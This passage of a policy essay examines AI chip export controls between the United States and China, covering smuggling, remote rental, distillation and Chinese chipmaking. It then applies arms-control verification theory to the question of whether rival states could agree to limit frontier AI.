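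China proposed its own controls on 16 October. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would add 40 technologies to a list of exports that are banned or need a licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that 23 of them are AI technologies, including AI that can write and modify malicious code by itself. Expansión's *China busca limitar la exportación de tecnologías de IA* (2026) reports that China could ban exports of tools for malicious code and restrict other technology useful for hacking. China's commerce ministry argued that criminals or other groups might use such tools against power grids, armed forces or government systems.

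This is close to the reason Anthropic gave for restricting Mythos. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* also mentions the American order of June, but no source shows that it caused the Chinese proposal. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, and many of its AI rules seem aimed more at protecting Chinese companies' technology than at preventing attacks. General-purpose models would need a licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training or ranked among the world's top ten. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, running a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export.

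The ministry opened a month-long public consultation, so the final rules could differ. But exporters had to start registering the listed technologies immediately, which lets the government see what companies are sending abroad before it decides which exports to stop.

The largest gap in the draft is for open-weight models, because it exempts technology that is already public and could give open-source projects automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that these provisions give companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. A ban on hacking tools would mainly affect specialised programs that Chinese companies keep private, while a published general-purpose model with the same skill would remain available to anyone who had downloaded it.

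## Whether controls on AI chips slow a rival

No government can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded, but it may be able to keep a rival from getting the hardware to train the next one. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022 by restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips. This is control by denial, in which a state withholds something its rival needs instead of asking it for a promise.

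Chip controls can aim to halt a rival (keep it from ever reaching a capability), slow it (make it get there later than it otherwise would), or widen the lead over it. Suppose a Chinese company would have matched some American model in January, and chip controls delay it until June. If American companies pause for the same five months, their lead is no larger than before. If they speed up instead, their lead can grow even if the controls have no effect in China.

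The aim of the controls has shifted. According to Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules*, the first rules were meant to freeze China's development of the supercomputers used to develop nuclear weapons and AI systems like ChatGPT. By 2026, supporters mostly talked about keeping the American lead as large as possible.

The case for chip controls rests on five premises:

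- Frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, and these are scarce.
- The United States and its allies decide who gets them.
- Little leaks past the controls.
- The rival cannot soon make good enough chips of its own.
- The controlling government keeps enforcing the rules when this becomes costly.

To halt China, all five would have to hold almost perfectly, since one large cluster of smuggled chips might be enough to train a dangerous model. Slowing China is much easier, because the controls only have to leave it with less useful computing power than it would have bought in an open market.

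### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. The important limit for AI was on how fast chips could pass data to each other, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers prefer, soon made a slower version for China called the H800. It passed data at less than half the speed of Nvidia's best chip, but Reuters reported that it would take only 10 to 30 per cent longer on some AI tasks. The Chinese company Tencent expected H800s to cut the training time for its largest model from 11 days to four, because even the slowed chips were better than the ones it had.

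BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and also stopped sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, BIS added checks for the foreign factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

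The government then alternately tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, another weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it relented in July. After a trade truce with Beijing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The bureau loosened the controls further in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license certain advanced chips for China, including Nvidia's powerful H200, and had them consider each application instead. The rule limited shipments of a chip to China to half of those to American customers and required buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

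The biggest tightening came on 16 November 2026, in a rule that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. The rule also made it harder for Chinese designers to get chips from foreign factories, and scrapped a Biden-era worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had already stopped enforcing.

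### Who needs the chips, and who makes them

Developers at the frontier need a great deal of compute, but followers need much less. James Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says that each frontier advance takes more computing power than the last, while matching a given level of capability takes less and less as methods improve.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It scores 150 on Epoch's index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148 and took about one-eleventh as much computation. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 still took much less computation to train.

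The second premise, that the United States and its allies control the supply, is the strongest of the five. Chips are physical goods, so nobody can copy them over the internet as people could the encryption programs of the 1990s. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them from China since 2019. David Feith, who supports tighter controls, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the Chinese company Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the figure for the United States, about 6.9 million.

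But the United States depends on foreign companies to check their customers. Lennart Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC broke the rules by supplying Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Huawei got about three million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. Heim estimates that the finished chips had as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2022.

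### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China in two ways. The first adds up cases in which prosecutors or journalists claim that chips left legal channels, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch lowers this total for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it for undetected cases, arriving at about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold, which gives about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power at the time.

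The true figure could easily be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. On the available evidence, investigators may have found 80 per cent of it or only 10 per cent.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. Large cases are also easier to notice, so small traders may handle a bigger share than the list suggests. Still, if a few big intermediaries move most of the chips, the government could enforce the controls without catching every courier.

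Some evidence suggests that enforcement works. After the United States threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some of the trade may have moved to other countries. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had begun tracking where its chips are, which should make smuggling harder and could help verify compliance with a future agreement.

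Chinese companies also got around the limits legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that were made for games and design work and perform just below the threshold for controls.

### Renting chips abroad

From October 2023, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips through foreign subsidiaries, but the rules did not clearly stop them from renting time on such chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's top importers of AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

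ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. They made up a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100s, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. IFP puts the overall share at nearly a quarter. These estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate in April was more than a third, and its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claimed only to have the national total right to within a factor of ten.

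The November rule applies once a data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, that many chips would take about seven months to do the computation that went into Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence for experiments and small models, but hardly enough for a new flagship model.

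In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of rented compute that the rule actually stops will delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title therefore correspond to stopping about half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the effect on AI models themselves to be smaller than this delay in compute.

Several gaps could weaken the rule. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show a customer. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An inspector would have to establish whether that customer was using the chips to rank videos or to train a chatbot. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company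 that can no longer rent computing power in Johor might be able to rent it in Virginia.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, gives a company some of the benefit of a rival's chips without access to them. American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that distillation lets a follower skip much of this computation. In one experiment, training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Both models belonged to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that many developers legitimately distil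 their own models. American companies object when rivals take answers from their models without permission.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, a gain it considers as valuable as having four times as many chips. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation and credits changes in the model's design.

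Chip controls cannot stop distillation, so American companies have begun to fight it themselves. Anthropic claims that its countermeasures have cut the amount of data taken by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but warns that the effect may not last. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes a source as saying that Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. If so, a defence by two companies mostly shifts distillation to other companies' models.

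Even a perfect block on distillation would leave China some of the advantages of following the US. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. A company a few months behind can read about methods that worked and avoid using its chips on those that failed. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

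### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

For now, Chinese chips are weaker and scarcer. Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. China's factories have trouble making both processors and memory. Shayne Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that only 26 per cent of the advanced chips from SMIC, China's main chipmaker, are usable, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type of fast memory that Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, only a fifth of its output works.

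The same article mentions a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. That increase would not necessarily mean that Chinese chips had replaced foreign ones, because market share can rise without any increase in production. If Chinese factories supply 40 of every 100 chips and foreign sales then fall from 60 to five, the Chinese share rises to 89 per cent, but the country gets only 45 chips instead of 100.

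Leading developers have begun to train models on chips designed in China, which is better evidence of progress. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that the next version of its Qwen model was training on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's chips for its next flagship model, according to Gulf News. But a chip designed in China may still be made in a foreign factory. After the November rule, TSMC and Samsung reportedly paused shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

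Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 a critical year because it should show whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through a long training run. So the premise that substitutes come late looks right for 2026 and probably for 2027. After that, the timing depends on whether Chinese factories learn to make enough working chips, which is much harder to predict.

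### Whether Washington keeps its resolve

The Megaspeed case suggests that weak enforcement was a bigger problem than weak rules. The Commerce Department was already investigating the company, and Nvidia had compared Megaspeed's purchases with the chips it could find. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises reports that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and for months did not blacklist the company despite pressure from other parts of the government. The department acted on 23 November 2026, after leaks about personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had caused a public scandal. Huang later told Congress that he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. BIS had been stricter with ByteDance and Alibaba, returning their applications for 1.12 million H200 chips in South-East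 Asia without approving them.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the November rule, but Commerce has to enforce it. Commerce will decide licences case by case, without published criteria, and operators that already rent to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers, which suggests it doubted that it already had them. It now argues that its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. A data-centre owner with billions of dollars at stake might well ask a court to decide.

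China can put pressure on Washington too. According to GZERO Media, Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war was effective enough to make President Trump back down. Washington then suspended the affiliates rule, and the H200 decision came soon after. Looser chip controls are an obvious concession for a president who wants a trade deal, so the last of the five premises seems the weakest.

### Rhodium's forecasts for 2030

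Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, has modelled the effects of softer and stricter American policy. Its model compares the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, Trump treats chips as a bargaining tool and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through the big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, act against smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

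| American compute as a multiple of China's | Transactional policy | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip output grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

Strict enforcement leads to a larger gap in every row, but by 2030 Chinese chip output matters as much as American policy. If strict controls cause China to expand its factories quickly, the right comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and a transactional policy with slow growth. The gap in 2030 is then 5-fold under both policies, and strict enforcement gives the United States only a larger lead in the years before.

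80,000 Hours offers a rough way to convert these multiples into time. It says the United States has about 16 times China's computing power and cites an estimate that this alone should put China 13 months behind. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. At that rate, the difference between the two policies amounts to two or three months of AI progress in 2027. In 2030 it amounts to nearly six months if Chinese output grows slowly, but only two or three if it grows quickly. These are guesses, especially since 80,000 Hours and Rhodium seem to count compute differently, but they suggest that a large multiple may produce a fairly modest delay.

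Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a mix of the two scenarios, in which Washington fears retaliation too much to enforce its rules fully while Beijing goes on building its own chip industry. In both scenarios the United States also has to prevent smuggling and unregulated rentals, which it has not yet managed to do.

### The first signs after November 2026

Within two weeks of the November rule, reports appeared that it was slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November, but one of Reuters' sources said the rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly feared that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year and delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, to the middle of 2027.

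The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its original date. The same source blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay. Moonshot's estimate is a worst-case forecast, and the company was already looking for computing power in Europe. In both cases the sources were anonymous. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation affects updates to existing models first, while the loss of rented chips affects the long initial training of new ones. If he is right, most of the rule's effect will not appear before 2027.

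Other evidence is firmer. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, which a listed company has little reason to invent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asian data centres, which one would expect if Chinese tenants had left. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Large companies can use their stockpiles for now, but smaller ones such as Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and need new models to attract investors.

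### Why a small gap does not prove failure

Critics of the controls point out that Chinese models remain close behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But its data end in May, so they cannot show the November rule's effect. The gap also depends on the test used. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes research that found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen, perhaps without meaning to.

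A test score is also weak evidence of how much AI a country can use. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make enough to meet demand. Similarly, a developer short of chips can put most of them into one impressive model and then have too few left to serve customers or try out new ideas. If AI's economic and military value comes mainly from running millions of copies, the controls could do China a lot of harm that test scores would not show.

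The most basic problem is that nobody can observe how far behind China would have been without the controls. If Chinese companies could have matched each American model in one month, a four-month gap means the controls slowed them by three months. If they would have been four months behind anyway, the controls did not slow them. There is also no earlier period for comparison, because the first rules came out less than two months before ChatGPT. Just Security puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months, but the controls were in force throughout that period.

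For the same reason, a large gap would not prove that the controls worked. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan attributed Chinese developers' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could not have bought nearly as many chips as the American companies even without the controls.

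The evidence therefore shows that the controls have not stopped a rival's progress but have probably slowed it. Companies smuggle, rent and stockpile chips at great expense, which they would not do if chips made little difference. It is still largely guesswork how much the controls have slowed a rival and how much of the American lead comes from them.

### Leverage later or time now

Opponents of tighter controls think the United States is giving up a long-term advantage for a short-term one. Huang has long argued that it should keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Once a supplier cuts off a customer, it can no longer threaten to do so, and the customer has good reason to find another source. A column in the Hindustan Times defends offshore rental on similar grounds, arguing that it drew Chinese demand away from China's own chipmakers and that the data centres were in friendly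 countries, where Americans might be able to see what passed through them. Chan expects the new rules to widen the gap at first, but also to make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign pressure over time.

Huang's company would profit from the sales he recommends, but that doesn't make him wrong. A bigger problem for his argument is that Beijing doesn't seem to want China to depend on American chips. When Washington offered H200 chips in January 2026, Beijing told companies to hold off, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Opponents of the controls can reply that more than three years of restrictions led Beijing to do this. Even if they are right, selling more chips now would probably not restore the old relationship. American companies also lose little revenue from the controls at present, because chips are scarce and other customers buy whatever China cannot.

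Supporters of controls think the next few years matter far more than 2030. Anthropic argues that tighter limits on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. The argument depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If this soon speeds up progress greatly, a country six months ahead at the right moment may extend its lead, and it will hardly matter that its rival makes good chips in 2030. If progress stays gradual, the lead will fade, but China will still have its new chip industry, and opponents of controls will have been right. Anthropic also has an interest in controls because it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

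Supporters also hope that controls will improve safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is longer. Dario Amodei similarly argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take more care. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, but she found that the implicit answer was always "the larger, the better".

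The controls also make China less secure, which is how a security dilemma begins. China has accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain" and has proposed export controls of its own, including on AI hacking tools. Each further restriction gives Chinese leaders more reason to spend on chips and to steal models they can no longer copy. It may also make them less willing to believe that the United States would slow down once it felt safely ahead.

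## Agreements between rivals and the problem of checking them

A government can restrict chip exports without its rival's consent, but the rival then has a strong incentive to smuggle chips or make its own. An agreement requires both sides' consent and limits both. If two states would each rather hold back together than race, they could agree to do so and save the cost of racing. Yet states have mostly armed without such agreements, and in 2016 they spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces.

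Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse to let each other check compliance because access good enough to prove it may also reveal secrets that help the rival. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that each side expects the other to cheat. They find this incomplete, because a state that intends to keep its promise can prove it by letting the other side look. The hunters in Rousseau's story would all stay at their posts if each could see the others, and even states whose aims conflict could rely on a deal if any cheating came to light at once.

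### Deals that need no inspectors

Some agreements escape the trade-off because each side can watch the other from outside. Coe and Vaynman work out when this is enough, using a model with two states. One of them, here called the builder, could develop a new weapon in secret. The other, the watcher, offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. A deal without inspectors is possible if

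δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The terms are:

- δ: how much a payoff in the next period is worth today
- λ: the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period
- τ: the chance that the watcher's own spies and satellites detect an effort that has not yet succeeded
- S: the surplus from the deal, meaning what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war
- k: what the builder pays to try for one period
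- W: what the builder can expect once it has the weapon
- V: what the builder can expect if the deal collapses and the watcher punishes it

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the deterrent. S is the largest reward the watcher can offer. The builder loses it if the effort succeeds, since everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the effort fails and the watcher notices.

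Suppose, in arbitrary units, that δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.5, S is 5 and W − V is 20. The temptation is −0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.4. If the watcher has a 10 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each period, the deterrent is 0.95 × 0.19 × 5, or about 0.9, and the builder cheats. If the chance is 30 per cent, the deterrent rises to about 1.76 and the deal holds. The break-even point is about 22 per cent. The deal can hold with such unreliable detection because the builder usually needs many periods to finish. A 30 per cent chance per period gives the watcher a 73 per cent chance of catching a persistent cheat before the weapon is ready, compared with 47 per cent when the chance per period is 10 per cent.

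A deal is much harder to reach when the builder can succeed quickly. If the builder's chance of success doubles to 20 per cent a period and nothing else changes, the watcher needs a 62 per cent chance of detection instead of 22. A deal also needs more monitoring when cheating would bring a larger advantage. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none.

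### What inspectors see by accident

If spies and satellites are not good enough, the builder can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But inspectors looking for one weapon also see how the guards work, which stores are empty and what else the factory makes. This knowledge improves the watcher's prospects in a war or an arms race, perhaps enough to make attacking better than keeping the deal. A builder that expects this will keep the inspectors out.

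A deal with inspectors therefore needs enough access to deter the builder from cheating, but not so much that the watcher prefers to exploit what it learns. If the builder in the example needs at least 22 per cent detection to stay honest, but anything above 15 per cent would expose it to attack, no level of access will work. Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon, because the builder could open everything at no risk and both sides would save the cost of racing.

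Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a striking example of the problem of checking agreements between rivals. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside, because Iraq had hidden such work successfully before. Inspectors could have confirmed it, but only by searching Saddam's palaces and questioning the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him from assassination. Washington was trying to get him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams, so Iraq obstructed visits to these sites. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003, but American officials took the obstruction as proof that it was hiding them, and the United States invaded that year.

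A state may refuse inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of land and air forces to check on Germany. Britain refused to accept them for itself because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so.

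Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. When the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning intermediate-range missiles, in 1980–83, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. In the second round, the Americans proposed inspecting only one production site, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

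The change came partly because political leaders in Moscow concluded that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening it. Negotiations depend on the trade-off as leaders perceive it, and officials who dislike a deal have reason to exaggerate it. This makes Coe and Vaynman's theory harder to test, because a government that refuses inspections for some other reason will usually cite security. Still, they find the trade-off in three very different settings, whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries.

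### Why some technologies are harder to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe link the trade-off to two properties of the technology. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on how different the military version looks, whether people build and deploy it differently, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as commercial ones. When distinguishability is low, an outsider needs more access to detect cheating.

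Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has low integration because it is expensive and has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the host country's tanks or car industry. When integration is high, the same access reveals more.

Vaynman and Volpe applied both measures to 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves. Five of these changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes:

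| Zone | Distinguishable? | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | High | 16 | 16 |
| Detection constraint | No | Low | 6 | 3 |
| Dead zone | No | High | 5 | 1 |

In the disclosure zone, which includes aircraft, artillery and warships, states mostly relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see. Of the 16 agreements in this zone, victors imposed three on a defeated country. In the detection zone, states accepted intrusive inspections over a narrow range of activities, as with nuclear material.

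The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Rivals reached an agreement only on biological weapons, and it has no means of verification, so the Soviet Union could run a huge secret programme after signing. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans said the shuttle would never be a weapon, but they couldn't find a way to prove it.

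The pattern is clear, but it rests on only five episodes, some of which are weak evidence. Vaynman and Volpe count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although it is doubtful that anyone wanted one. Their scoring also leaves room for judgement. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have the same scores, with low distinguishability, few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet chemical weapons are in the detection zone, with an elaborate inspection system, and biological weapons are in the dead zone, so a technology's scores alone evidently don't decide whether states can agree.

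Technologies can also move between zones. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and stayed on well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets mattered separately. Both probably helped, since a satellite photograph is more useful when the two kinds of rocket look different.

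### Battleships, reactors and chemical plants

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy without any inspectors. It set the total tonnage of the three largest navies in the ratio 5:5:3. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Small violations were harder to spot. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered it was well over the treaty limit for its class. But the navies did not need to know every ship's exact weight, because a few hidden tons would not decide a war.

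The treaty held down spending on large warships for over a decade, while competition continued in almost everything else. Navies built large cruisers up to the permitted size, and the treaty did not limit air forces. Large warships were easy to count, which made the treaty possible but did not stop a dissatisfied Japan from giving notice in 1934 that it would leave. The limits lapsed two years later.

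Nuclear safeguards depend on inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff check the accounts, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it has to account for small amounts. The system at first covered only declared sites. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside its declared one. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

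The inspection system under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the model people most often suggest for AI, but it is not really an agreement between rivals. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them, and most inspections take place in other countries. An agreement on frontier AI would have to put inspectors in the United States and China, the two countries with the most to hide. A closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites.

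The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is more encouraging in one respect, because governments and chemical companies accepted routine inspections of commercial plants even though factories everywhere use chemicals that could also go into weapons. The companies can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets. Since armies had few other uses for chemical weapons, the inspections revealed little about the rest of their forces. By July 2023 the member states had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, held back some of its weapons, and investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

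Biological weapons never got such a system. Negotiators spent years on an inspection plan, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials raised both problems of the dead zone, arguing that the plan would fail to catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

### Where AI belongs

General-purpose AI seems to belong in the dead zone too. Its civilian and military versions are often identical, and both armed forces and businesses use it for a growing range of work. An inspector in a large data centre might come close to customers' records, military software and the trained model itself. The trade-off is unusually severe because a spy who got access to the model's files could copy the whole model, whereas an inspector at a missile factory can learn how a missile works but can't take one away.

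Vaynman and Volpe's data do not include AI, and their rules would probably exclude it, since they leave out technologies that only serve as components or improve other weapons. They expect that most of these would score as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and no international agreement limits any of them. But they add that states gain little from mutual restraint in such technologies, so nobody tries very hard to agree on limits. AI could be different if both governments came to believe that a race might end in disaster for everyone. In the worked example, doubling the surplus S from 5 to 10 raises the deterrent to 1.8 at a detection rate of only 10 per cent, so the deal would hold without better monitoring. This helps only if both leaders believe in the danger, and their public statements show little sign of that so far.

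Supporters of verification reply that an agreement could limit the large clusters of chips that train frontier models, rather than AI in general. These clusters are physical, expensive and scarce. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, training such a model in 100 days would take about 19,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. With cooling, they would use about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. A site like this is hard to hide from satellites, power companies and chip sellers. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the clusters are much easier to distinguish than the software that runs on them.

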